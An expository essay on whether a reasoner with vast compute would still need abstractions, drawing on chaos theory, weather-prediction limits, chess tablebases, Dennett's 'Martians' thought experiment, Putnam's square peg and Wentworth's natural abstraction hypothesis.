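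Chess players have good rules for some simple endings. Suppose a lone king is chasing a pawn that no other piece can help or block. If the pawn moves first, the king catches it when the king is no more moves from the promotion square than the pawn is. This one comparison replaces a search through many sequences of moves, and it is exact apart from special cases such as a pawn's initial double step.

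The tables have also corrected human rules. In 1983 Ken Thompson's tables showed that two bishops generally beat a knight, in at most 66 moves. Players had believed since the nineteenth century that the knight could hold out if it reached a certain defensive position. The grandmaster John Nunn later used such tables to write explanations of difficult endings. A post in the forum thread *Complete 7-piece tablebases are out!* mentions another author who was using the seven-piece tables to revise an endgame book.

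But nobody has produced a comparable explanation of the 549-move win. For hundreds of moves the pieces shift around with no progress that a person can recognise. Nobody has found a short set of principles behind the win, and there may not be one. Researchers have had more success teaching grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, a chess network that has to evaluate positions because it can't calculate them all to the end of the game.

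A program with the seven-piece tables can look up the result of a position, so it needs no concept of a defensive position or even of a threat. This is the clearest case of compute replacing abstractions, but complete tables exist only for positions with up to seven pieces. The full game has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, and programs that play it still need a way to judge positions without searching to the end of the game.

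### Which abstractions more compute removes

Part of this history supports the argument that more compute leads to fewer abstractions. Aircraft engineers can now calculate large eddies, climate modellers can calculate storms, and chess programs don't need endgame principles. In fluids and weather, however, each improvement still needed another formula at a smaller scale, for the air next to a wing or the droplets in a cloud. More compute might eventually replace some of these formulas too, but the cube rules make progress slow.

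Lift, drag, climate types and the shape of a protein are different, because they are what people want to know. A simulation with smaller cells produces more numbers, but somebody still has to turn them into a lift coefficient. More compute makes these abstractions more accurate but gives no one a reason to drop them. A reasoner with other interests might not need them, so the number of abstractions it keeps depends on its questions as well as its compute.

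Protein structure and medium-range weather are the two cases where a learned shortcut outperformed the step-by-step method on a question that people cared about. In both, the shortcut was learned from a large record of earlier answers, which took decades of experiments, observations and simulation to build. Engineers are now building such records to train neural networks. *HiLiftAeroML* (2026), for example, is a collection of large-eddy simulations of aircraft. On its finer, adapted grid, the simulated lift and drag agree reasonably well with wind-tunnel measurements. The simulations use a formula for the flow near the surface, so a network trained on them will also learn the effects of that formula.

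## Why missing information keeps abstractions in use

Every weather simulation starts from measurements, which are never exact. More compute lets a forecaster run more steps from a given starting state, but it doesn't make the measurements more accurate. A reasoner can therefore fail to predict a system because it lacks the compute to run the steps or because it doesn't know the starting state precisely enough.

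Rule 30 started from a single black cell is hard to predict only because it has no known shortcut, since its starting state is known exactly. The chaotic rule that replaces x with 4x(1 − x) has an exact shortcut, but it is still hard to predict when the starting value is known only approximately. The shortcut computes x from an angle θ that doubles at every step, so any error in θ doubles too. Someone who knows θ to 50 binary digits knows almost nothing about x after 50 steps, however fast their computer is.

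### How errors grow

James Clerk Maxwell described this sensitivity to small differences in the 1870s, but it became a field of its own only after the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a paper on it in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the usual mathematical form. If two starting states differ by a small amount d, then after time t they typically differ by about

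d·e^(λt).

The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average rate at which nearby states separate, and it is positive in a chaotic system. The separation stops growing once it is as large as the system allows.

A prediction is useful for as long as the error stays below some tolerance D. Setting d·e^(λT) equal to D gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(D/d).

Measuring the starting state to one more decimal digit divides d by ten, which adds about 2.3/λ to the horizon no matter how many digits are already known. A thousandfold improvement in measurement therefore adds only about 6.9/λ to the horizon of a chaotic system, whereas a thousandfold increase in compute makes the horizon of a one-dimensional automaton about 32 times longer.

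A prediction can stay accurate even as its error grows. If a number grows by 10 per cent at every step, so does any error in it, and an estimate that starts within 1 per cent of the truth stays within 1 per cent. In a chaotic system, predictions become less accurate because the error grows while the system's values stay within a fixed range.

### Twelve bounces

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works out the growth for an idealised table without friction. A ball bounces between three disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres and at least L = 5 centimetres from the others.

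1. Suppose the ball's path would pass a distance b from the centre of a disk. The ball hits the disk at a point where the surface is tilted by an angle θ, and b = R sin θ.
2. Shift the path sideways by a tiny distance d. The angle θ changes by d/(R cos θ), which is at least d/R.
3. The ball bounces off at the same angle to the surface as it arrived, so its new direction changes by twice as much, or at least 2d/R.
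4. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the original and shifted paths are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is 5d.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after twelve bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the next disk in the centre could miss it. A launcher accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre would allow predictions about five bounces ahead. Making it a hundred thousand times more accurate would add only seven more bounces.

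Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than twelve bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. For an 80-gram ball, however, the principle allows a precision of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, though vibrating atoms in the ball and the disks would interfere long before that. Even those seven extra digits of precision would extend the prediction only from about twelve bounces to about 22.

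Good pinball players get around the limit by avoiding the disks. They catch the ball on a flipper, which removes the accumulated error, and then aim it up a ramp that brings it back. A reasoner that can keep measuring and correcting a system doesn't have to predict it far ahead.

### Particle 57

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, uses a box of gas to explain why even a very powerful mind might need some human concepts. The box contains numbered particles that follow classical mechanics, and the task is to predict the velocity of particle 57 after a long time.

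A reasoner can calculate a gas particle's velocity if it knows the starting state precisely enough and has enough compute to simulate the gas's whole history. Otherwise, the best it can do is use the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each velocity and depends only on the particles' mass and average energy.

The energy determines the distribution because of how many ways the particles can share it. Suppose N particles have total energy E, and after a long time every way of sharing it is equally likely. The number of possible arrangements for the other particles grows roughly as their energy to the power 3N/2. If particle 57 has energy u, the others have only E − u, which multiplies their number of arrangements by

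(1 − u/E)^(3N/2) ≈ e^(−3Nu/2E).

The probability of a velocity is therefore proportional to e^(−3u/2a), where a = E/N is the average energy per particle. The formula depends on the starting state only through a.

Soares describes a "vast barren plateau" between this distribution and a perfect simulation. A slightly cleverer reasoner doesn't find a better quantity than energy that improves the prediction a little. This follows from the horizon formula. A molecule of ordinary air collides several billion times a second and travels nearly two hundred times its own width between collisions. By the pinball calculation, each collision multiplies an error by a hundred or more and so uses up at least two digits of precision. Predicting a molecule's velocity one second ahead would take more than ten billion correct digits for its starting position, and having five billion would help no more than having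 five.

Soares infers that even a superintelligence has to use energy, or something equivalent, to make this prediction. But with unlimited compute, the reasoner could simulate every starting state that fits its measurements and count how often particle 57 ends up with each velocity. It would get the same distribution without the concept of energy. So missing information determines the best available answer but not the method. For a box of gas, there are so many states to try that the formula is the only realistic method.

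### What survives the scrambling

John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, has built a general account of abstraction on examples like this. He uses billiard balls that roll without friction and lose no energy when they collide. After enough collisions, even a tiny initial uncertainty makes it impossible to predict where the balls are. But their total energy, their number and the size of the table stay the same. Physicists describe a gas by the equivalent quantities, which are its energy, number of particles and volume.

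On this account, an abstraction summarizes the information about a system that still matters far away from it in time or space. Chaos erases the rest or, if the system's later states fully determine its earlier ones, mixes it with details that nobody knows. For example, if someone flips two coins in secret and reveals only that they match, the listener learns how the coins are related but can't tell how either one landed without knowing the other.

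In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, the host asks why anyone in a deterministic world should be uncertain at all. Wentworth answers that observers are part of the world they are measuring. A person is made of far fewer atoms than the rest of the universe, so those atoms can't record the states of all the others unless the universe has some extremely simple structure.

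Most of the things people have concepts for, such as windows, aren't conserved quantities. Wentworth's broader idea is that the useful facts about a thing are the ones that can also be learned from other parts of the world. Someone who forgot everything about one window in a building could still work out a lot about it, such as its likely height and tint, from the other windows.

Soares examined one of the theorems meant to support this idea. It concerns an infinite collection of random quantities and a process that repeatedly picks one of them and redraws it at random, given the current values of the others. F is the fullest summary of the collection that this process never changes. According to the theorem, once F is known, any finite amount of information about the collection provides almost no further information about quantities far enough along any sequence drawn from it.

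Soares accepted the theorem but objected that it works only for infinitely many quantities, and there are only finitely many windows. He couldn't find a version that held even approximately for finitely many quantities.

A coin with an unknown bias shows what goes wrong. With infinitely many flips, redrawing one doesn't change the overall fraction of heads, so F includes the bias. With a thousand flips, each redraw can shift the fraction slightly, and after enough redraws the fraction could be almost anything. The process then conserves nothing, even though the flips still share information about the coin.

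Wentworth and David Lorell later proved results about what they call natural latents, and these hold for finitely many quantities. A natural latent must, at least approximately, make the quantities independent of each other once it is known, and it must still be possible to work it out if any one of them is missing. The coin's bias meets both conditions, since the flips are independent once the bias is known and 999 flips reveal it almost as well as a thousand. Any other summary that makes the quantities independent must then contain approximately the information in the natural latent. This answers the objection about infinity, but the results don't show which systems have natural latents, so that has to be checked case by case.

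### How far ahead the weather is predictable

Weather is the best-studied case of missing information limiting how far ahead we can predict. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Later studies with better models mostly put the limit at two weeks or slightly more, and at over twenty days in the tropics.

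In *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, Craig and Selz estimate that forecasters could predict large-scale weather outside the tropics about one week further ahead than they do now. They expect most of the improvement to come from better estimates of the atmosphere's starting state.

Smaller errors grow faster in the atmosphere, so the horizon formula is too optimistic in implying that ever better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. Tiny errors first spread through thunderstorms and can completely change the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours, then gradually affect larger weather systems.

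A rough calculation shows how this can put a fixed limit on how far ahead forecasters can predict. In turbulence, an eddy of size ℓ lasts for a time proportional to ℓ^(2/3), and an error at one scale takes about that long to reach eddies twice as large. Each time forecasters halve the size of the smallest eddies they can measure, they gain only 63 per cent as much forecast time as from the previous halving. Even with infinitely many halvings, the total gain would be only 2.7 times the first.

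Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested this with a physical model called ICON. They ran groups of forecasts from almost identical starting states and reduced the differences between those states in stages, from the size of today's measurement errors to a thousandth of that. The first tenfold reduction extended the forecast horizon steadily, as the formula predicts. After that the gains shrank, and the horizon levelled off at about 12 to 13 days. The exact figure depends on how much error a user will accept.

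None of the learned weather models tested consistently reproduced the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. In some, errors grew at the same rate however small they were, as if no such limit existed. Others showed a limit, but it came from numerical noise, and in two of them the noise disappeared when the model ran on a different type of processor.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that this defect is also why learned models forecast so well. The models' training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so the models learn the average effect of those motions without the rapid error growth.

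The team tested the idea on Lorenz's simplified model of the atmosphere, which has 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them with about a seventh of the error of networks given every variable at every step. Both kinds started from correct values, so the errors came from imperfections in the rules they had learned. An imperfect rule has much the same effect as an imperfect measurement, and here it caused less error in the less detailed description.

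The team found the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, a learned model that comes in versions with different time steps. Forecasts from the version with 24-hour steps stayed useful for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the one-hour version. This comparison is less clear because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, giving it more chances to introduce errors of its own.

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a learned model, to test how far ahead the weather could be forecast from better starting states. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce the difference between the model's forecast and what happened. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent. In a smaller set of forecasts adjusted over 32 days, some skill remained until day 33.

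These results don't show that the atmosphere is predictable for a month. GraphCast works on a coarse grid and lacks the rapid growth of small-scale errors that is thought to cause the two-week limit. The adjustments could also have compensated for GraphCast's mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21 per cent on day four, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast on the same day.

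Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), supports that suspicion. They left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each forecast. Over ten days this reduced the error by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent from adjusting the starting state. A better fit therefore doesn't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. They write that the new work "raises uncertainty" about their earlier interpretation.

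Beyond the predictability horizon, a detailed simulation can be worse than a simple average. A single simulated forecast for a day three months away is effectively a random day from the right season. If the temperature on such days varies around its seasonal average with variance σ², forecasting the average gives an expected squared error of σ². A perfect simulator that started from slightly wrong measurements would have an expected squared error of 2σ², because its forecast varies as much as the weather does, and independently of it. Averaging many simulations removes the extra error, but the result is the seasonal average.

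### Where the full state is known

No information is missing in a game of chess, because both players can see the exact position. The same is true of a cellular automaton with a known starting row, a computer program with known inputs, and any question in pure mathematics. In these cases only limited compute prevents exact prediction, so measurement error can't explain why abstractions are useful. Wentworth accepts in the AXRP interview that his framework doesn't yet handle mathematical concepts such as a group, although he expects a more general version to do so.

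Simulation can still be useful when some information is missing. A poker player holding two cards knows that an opponent has one of 1,225 possible pairs, and a computer can try them all. A cryptographic random number generator may hide only 256 bits, but trying every possibility would take 2²⁵⁶ attempts. In practice, only a reasoner with unlimited compute could use a long stretch of output to identify the hidden bits and predict the rest.

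Physical systems differ in how much missing information limits prediction. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) lists weather and solar storms as chaotic, and food webs and markets as probably chaotic. The movement of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic too, but errors in predicting it probably take at least 100,000 years to grow noticeably. Earthquakes are hard to predict for other reasons, including the difficulty of measuring conditions inside a fault. A protein usually folds into the same final shape from different starting positions, so not knowing the exact start matters little.

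The human brain is the most disputed case. AI Impacts reports that where neurons behave chaotically, errors typically grow substantially in less than a second, and it argues that even the best possible copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original. But chaos is hard to distinguish from noise in recordings of whole brains, and much of what people do doesn't depend on the details. For example, anyone who knows that a person can multiply can predict that they will usually answer 56 when asked for seven times eight, without knowing what each neuron is doing.

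## What a simulator without concepts would still lack

Suppose a reasoner knew the state of every particle, including those in brains, and had enough compute to simulate them all faster than events unfold. It would not need abstractions to save compute or make up for missing information, but it might still need them for other purposes.

### Martians on Wall Street

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways of predicting what something will do. A predictor using the physical stance applies the laws of physics to the thing's physical make-up. One using the design stance assumes that it will work as designed, and so can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. One using the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expects it to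 act accordingly. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably in many different situations really has beliefs.

Another philosopher, Robert Nozick, objected by imagining Martians who find people as simple as an engineer finds a thermostat. They track the particles that make up Wall Street and calculate, days in advance, which ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average, without needing to think of anyone as wanting to buy or sell. Beliefs then look like a convenience for predictors who aren't good enough at physics.

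Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real, objective pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict the exact movements of his fingers on the phone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But they would not see that the market would have responded in the same way if he had dialled with a different finger or if someone else had placed the order.

He then imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. They hear Mrs Gardner on the phone with someone who is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour, and she tells the caller to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within an hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after many calculations, including how the car will avoid a collision by braking at a junction five miles away. The human succeeds without these calculations,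 which looks like magic to the Martian.

A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford pointed out that the human's prediction wouldn't surprise the Martian if it included the human in its calculation. Dennett agrees, but says the Martian would still be baffled that someone with so little information could produce a true sentence about the car. The Martian would know when the car would arrive and what the human would say, and would lack only an explanation of why the human's short method works.

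More simulation alone wouldn't supply that explanation. The Martian could rerun the day with the broker using a different finger, but the two runs would end in different states, because the new movement disturbs the air differently and such differences spread. The market responds "in the same way" only if one compares the share prices and ignores the air, so the Martian has to decide which differences count in order to find the pattern.

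Dennett also argues that the Martians can't lack the concepts of belief and desire altogether, because beings that observe, predict and communicate have to see themselves as having beliefs and goals. That is plausible for Martians who enter contests, but less so for a machine that only runs simulations. Dennett sees no reason to call such a machine intelligent, but even if he is right, that doesn't make its predictions any less accurate.

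### A chess player made of cells

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives a test for whether a pattern is real. Data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone can find that description. His example is a picture of 900 black and white dots that form alternating bars. Listing the dots takes 900 bits, but describing the bars takes far fewer. If some dots are the wrong colour, the description can include a list of the exceptions. When a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code needs about 730 bits for that list, so the full description can still be shorter than 900 bits. When half are wrong, there is no saving, so by this test there is no pattern.

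He applies the test to the Game of Life, where a large enough arrangement of cells can act as a general-purpose computer and therefore play chess. He cites an estimate that a self-reproducing arrangement containing such a computer would have about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the arrangement would be three kilometres across.

One way to predict what this machine will do is to update a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. If "a few" means three, that is about 10¹⁸ updates, or roughly thirty years at a billion a second. Someone who has worked out that the cells run a chess program can instead look for White's best move in their head and predict that the machine will play it. This is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and wreck the machine.

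A sceptic can reply that the chess description matters only to beings who can't compute the 10¹⁸ updates. Dennett grants in a footnote that physical predictions override the other kinds, though they usually take a prohibitive amount of computation. The Martians are assumed to be capable of it. Dennett's test doesn't mention the observer's powers, so the pattern is still there for them, but a reasoner can get the right answer without using every pattern, just as someone can add up a long list of even numbers correctly without noticing that they are even.

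The test also measures only the length of a description, not the time it takes to use. Rule 30's pattern passes easily, but its short description is the one a simulator already has. So a pattern can be real in this sense without offering a shortcut. The chess description is so valuable to people because it does offer a shortcut, but a predictor with unlimited compute doesn't need one.

### Did the bank fail?

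The Martians' simulation of Wall Street ends with a list of particles and their positions. The list contains all the information relevant to whether a certain bank failed, but the word "bank" doesn't appear in it. Determining whether the bank failed requires a map that assigns "yes" or "no" to each possible final state.

The chess machine also needs what Dennett calls an interpretation scheme, which specifies, for example, which stream of gliders counts as "rook takes queen". Even answering a much simpler question, such as whether a pattern produces gliders, requires a description above the level of cells. Zwirn points out that producing gliders is a property of a group of cells and has no meaning for a single one.

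Such a map resembles a projection in Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse-graining, but a reasoner that simulates everything doesn't need the summaries to follow a rule of their own. For example, anyone can find out whether row 1,000 of Rule 30 has more black cells than white by running the rule and counting, even though nobody knows a rule that predicts the count from earlier counts. Reading an answer therefore takes only a way of sorting states. This is less than a full abstraction, because it doesn't have to support predictions.

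The best objection is that the simulated world already contains people who know what a bank is. The Martians could find a simulated newspaper and read its headline, much as they predict the ink marks on the tape. This replaces a difficult map with an easier one, from particles to letters, but the Martians still have to understand the headline. They also need somebody in the simulation to have noticed the bank's losses, so there would be no headline if the bank were hiding them.

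In principle, a table with one entry for every possible state could replace the concept. For a row of 100 cells, it would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰. Unlimited compute would allow a table of any finite size, but whoever fills it in has to know which states count as "yes".

Which event counts as a failure isn't always a matter of fact. A bank can owe more than it owns and keep paying its customers for months before a regulator closes it. A simulation of every particle wouldn't determine whether the bank failed when its debts exceeded its assets or when the regulator closed it. Dennett describes two people who agree exactly on what a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running, because each counts different outputs as errors. He thinks that question has no answer.

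A reasoner needs some concept of a bank to ask a question about banks, but the calculation that answers it can be done entirely in terms of particles. A reasoner that asks only about particles does not need the concept at all. The argument does not settle whether a reasoner has to ask about banks.

### Forty choices

One run of a simulation shows what happens if the reasoner takes one particular course of action. To decide what to do, it has to compare several. With n yes-or-no choices there are 2ⁿ possible plans, and for 40 choices that makes

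2⁴⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776.

At one second per run, simulating every possible plan made of 40 two-way choices would take about 35,000 years. Plans that begin with the same choices can share the early part of a run. If the choices come at equal intervals, sharing reduces the work to 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2⁴⁰ segments, each a fortieth of a full run. That equals about 55 billion full runs, which would still take about 1,700 years.

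Dennett notes a similar explosion in the design of intelligent machines, where adding ten per cent more inputs or possible actions tends to make the machine more complex by orders of magnitude. Here, a ten per cent increase from 40 choices to 44 multiplies the number of plans by 16.

But the thought experiment grants the reasoner enough compute, and a trillion runs is a finite number. Chess endgame tables already cover far more positions than that. The count therefore shows how much compute planning by simulation takes, not that it is impossible. That amount rises so fast that a thousandfold increase in compute allows only ten more choices.

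A reasoner may not have to try every plan, either. If it tests 300 plans at random, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one is among the best 1 per cent. The reasoner only needs a way to score the results, not an understanding of the plans. This works well when good plans are common, but it fails for a lock with 40 switches that opens at only one setting. Abstractions don't help either if the lock gives no sign until every switch is right.

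Abstractions help most when good plans are rare but the choices have some structure. Suppose the 40 choices fall into four groups of ten, and the effects of the groups add up. The reasoner can then find the best setting for each group separately, which takes 4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096 runs instead of a trillion. Knowing that the groups are independent is an abstraction, because it lets the reasoner ignore thirty choices while it decides on the other ten.

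Simulation can also reduce the number of plans to consider when other people are involved. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, and Dennett thinks perhaps half a dozen of them have any merit. Two moves by each player give 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, possible sequences. A player who assumes that both sides will choose sensible moves has only 6⁴ = 1,296 to consider. A Martian that could simulate the opponent's brain would know the reply to every move, so it would only have to vary its own two moves, which takes 35² = 1,225 runs. That is close to the human's total, but the Martian doesn't have to treat the opponent as rational, and it would also foresee the opponent's blunders.

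The figure of 40 choices already depends on abstraction. "Order 500 shares" counts as one option only because the planner ignores the many ways of moving a finger or pronouncing the words. A reasoner that considered ten slightly different movements at each of 40 moments would face 10⁴⁰ plans. Most of the differences between these plans wouldn't matter, but the reasoner would have to simulate the plans to find that out.

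In another of Dennett's examples, a restaurant puts up a sign reading "Free Lunch". The sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more New Yorkers understand it. Its colour and typeface matter much less. A restaurant owner who groups possible signs by meaning has a short list to choose from, instead of an endless list of ways to arrange the ink.

Any planner with limited compute and many choices needs abstractions, however well it can simulate a single plan. Only a planner with enough compute to simulate every plan could do without them, and even that planner would need a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones. It could simply count cells if its goal were to have as many black cells as possible, but if its goal were to save the bank, it would again need an abstraction to sort states into those where the bank is saved and those where it isn't.

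### The square peg

In the 1970s the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a wooden board to argue that physics can't replace the explanations of other sciences. *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) describes the board as having a square hole 1 inch wide and a round hole 1 inch in diameter. A rigid cube 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one.

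Geometry explains why the cube can't pass through the round hole. For the cube to get through a hole, its centre has to cross the plane of the hole, and at that moment a slice through its centre has to fit inside the hole. Any flat slice through the centre of a cube has at least the area of one face, which here is (15/16)², or about 0.88 square inches. The round hole has an area of only π/4, or about 0.79 square inches. The cube therefore can't pass however one pushes or twists it, whether it is made of oak or steel.

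An atom-by-atom simulation would show one cube getting stuck after one particular push, and a different push would need another simulation. Putnam argued that the atomic account buries the relevant features (the shapes, sizes and rigidity) in irrelevant detail.

Sober objects that an explanation with too much detail is still an explanation. It would be wrong to say that the peg doesn't fit because it is green, since the colour has no effect, but the atoms do have one. He compares them with the carcinogens in cigarette smoke, which might differ between cigarettes but would still be relevant to why smokers get cancer. Lugg, in *Putnam on reductionism*, had earlier suggested that deducing the result might be enough to explain it, and that the atomic account's only fault might be that it isn't revealing.

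Putnam didn't mind whether people called the atomic account a terrible explanation or no explanation. He thought the geometric account was objectively better because it is more general, and scientists look for general laws. Sober answers that scientists also look for laws about the small-scale parts, so the search for general laws doesn't favour either level.

In *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details*, Haug defends the geometric explanation without relying on its generality. That explanation mentions only the width of the peg, the diameter of the hole and the stiffness of the materials. The atomic account adds the kinds of particle, the bonds between them and the angles of those bonds. On his view, these details would be irrelevant even if only one material in the universe could form a rigid peg. His example is a ball that moves in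 a straight line without spinning. One can describe it with an equation for its motion alone, or add a second equation stating that its spin is zero. Both descriptions fit exactly the same balls, but the second equation does not help explain where the ball is.

For one peg and one push, the simulator would lack only understanding. It would correctly predict that the peg gets stuck, and Sober is right that its account contains the causes. But the geometric argument also answers whether there is any way to get the peg through. The simulator can't settle that question, because there are infinitely many ways to push and twist a peg and each run tests only one.

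Simulation can settle some questions about all cases when there are few enough to check. Rule 110 never produces the block 01010, and a computer can confirm this by trying all 128 rows of seven cells that could come before it. Rule 30's centre column goes on for ever, but every run stops after a finite number of rows. If the column never settles into a repeating pattern, no run can show that. Showing it would require a proof that covers all the rows without listing their colours, as Jen's proof does for pairs of columns.

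## Whether the remaining concepts would be human ones

A reasoner with far more compute than people have would probably still use some abstractions. These could be the ones humans use, those plus many more, or mostly different ones. Or the reasoner might work well using internal processes that nobody could describe as a set of concepts.

### The case for shared concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many different kinds of mind will settle on roughly the same abstractions because of how the world is built. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth divides it into three claims. The first is that little of the information about any small part of the physical world reaches places far away. The second is that different minds under pressure to perform well will converge on similar abstractions. The third is that these are mostly the abstractions humans already use.

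The claim about the physical world has the most mathematics behind it. Wentworth's telephone theorem, named after the game of whispering a message down a line, applies to worlds where things directly affect only their neighbours. If an object is surrounded by nested shells, information about it can reach an outer shell only by passing through the inner ones, and no shell can restore what an earlier one lost. The amount of information therefore never rises from one shell to the next, and since it can't fall below zero, it has to level off. Far enough out, whatever information remains passes from shell to shell almost perfectly.

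Suppose a line of people passes on a yes or a no, and each person gets it wrong one time in ten. After twenty people, the answer is right 50.6 per cent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. If they sing the message and nobody ever gets the tune wrong, the last person learns the tune but almost nothing about the original answer.

The theorem describes what the surviving information must be like, but not how much of it there is. In a world that conserved many details, a useful summary of an object might be almost as long as a full description. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, slides from a Topos Institute talk, Wentworth argues that short summaries must often be enough, because otherwise science couldn't work as it does. An experimenter who wants a repeatable result has to control a handful of conditions, not the position of every atom in the laboratory. Wentworth gives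 the example of a water bottle, which contains an enormous number of particles, although six numbers describe its position and orientation.

The claim about different minds had less support when Wentworth gave the 2022 interview, and he said his theorems did not yet deal with agents. He argued that an agent trying to affect distant things can do so only through the information that travels that far, so it has to care about the same summaries.

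Wentworth supports the claim about human concepts by pointing to how quickly children learn words. A million black or white pixels can form 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different pictures. Any way of sorting these into apples and everything else is a possible meaning of the word "apple". A child who considered every meaning equally likely would need about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ labelled pictures to find the right one, yet children manage with one or two. They must start with a strong preference for a few of the possible meanings.

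Natural abstractions would explain that preference, but so would similar brains. Parents and children have nearly the same senses and needs, so they might favour the same meanings even if an alien would favour others. According to a comment under *Abstractions are not Natural*, people understand each other because of both their shared environment and their internal similarities, and the natural abstraction hypothesis is that the environment accounts for more of it.

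### A discrete set

Wentworth also claims, in his comments there, that the natural abstractions in any environment form a specific, discrete set. Weaker or more specialised minds may use only some of them, but he doesn't expect minds' concepts to vary continuously from one natural abstraction to the next.

Cellular automata show how such a set could arise. Rule 146 has a coarse version in which a block of three cells counts as black only if all three are black. Suppose all-white blocks counted as black too. The rows 111 111 111 and 111 111 000 would then look the same in coarse colours. After three steps, however, the middle block is 111 in the first case and 010 in the second, so with this small change the coarse colours no longer determine what happens next. Most human concepts are only approximately right, though, so small changes to their boundaries may matter less.

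Some parts of a concept are a matter of convention. Another commenter points out that different cultures have measured in metres, cubits and stadia, so the metre isn't a natural abstraction. But these cultures all measured distance, and all would agree that trees are taller than grass.

The hypothesis implies that most human concepts are natural, but not that humans have found every natural abstraction. A reasoner with more compute could therefore share most human concepts and have many others.

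### Senses, limits and goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when minds share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the minds are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue, even if it is otherwise identical to one with a colour camera.

Wentworth replies that minds with different senses can still converge on the same concepts, but must be more capable to do so. Humans can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. Another commenter mentions Tadoma, a method that lets deafblind people follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face. A reasoner with far more compute than ours could presumably also find ways around the limits of its senses.

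Differences in memory and processing power are harder to dismiss. The post's example is a tarantula, which wouldn't form the concept of Bulgaria even if someone showed it lectures on Bulgarian history. Conversely, if people have a concept mainly because it saves memory, a reasoner with plenty of memory may have no use for it.

An agent's concepts also depend on its goals. Honeybees use a dance to tell each other that there are flowers about 40 metres away. Humans don't need that category and took years of study to understand it. The post makes the same point with the pixel game, in which a player with limited memory learns the concepts of a top half and a bottom half. A second player with the same senses and memory would learn "rim" and "middle" instead if it scored points for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the 4-by-4 square inside it.

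Wentworth says one of the main things that would falsify the hypothesis is if minds with different goals or constraints didn't converge. But he adds that the goals and constraints have to reward fairly general abilities, and the minds have to actually acquire them. The pixel game rewards only one narrow skill.

Another commenter puts both players on the same board, where each has to predict which pixels the other will flip. The first player then needs the concepts of a rim and a middle. Similarly, any reasoner that lives among people has a reason to learn human concepts. But the rim matters in this game only because the second player cares about it, so the shared concepts would reflect the players' interests rather than features of the board that any mind would find.

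The condition about general abilities makes the hypothesis hard to test, because whenever two minds fail to converge, a defender can reply that one of them wasn't general enough. To rule this out, researchers would need a way to measure generality without looking at the minds' concepts. The post reports that the researcher Alex Altair suggested a more precise version of the claim, in which small changes to a mind's goals might change its abstractions only slightly, so that very different abstractions would require vastly different goals. The post's author knew of no work that had tested this.

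### One path through the pockets

Wolfram also expects very different minds to share part of their picture of the world. In his view, the core laws of physics follow from the observer's limited compute and its belief that it persists through time with a single thread of experience. A bigger brain of the same general kind has both features, so it would find the same core laws. A reasoner with a million times more compute than a human would still have limited compute, so the extra compute alone wouldn't exempt it from this argument.

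Beyond the core laws, he expects much less agreement. The network of pockets of reducibility is infinite, and each path through it leads to a different tower of abstractions. Humans took one path, largely through accidents of history. They learned to treat numbers separately from the things they counted, then invented algebra, and later built further abstractions such as function spaces. Bigger brains or AIs could take many other paths.

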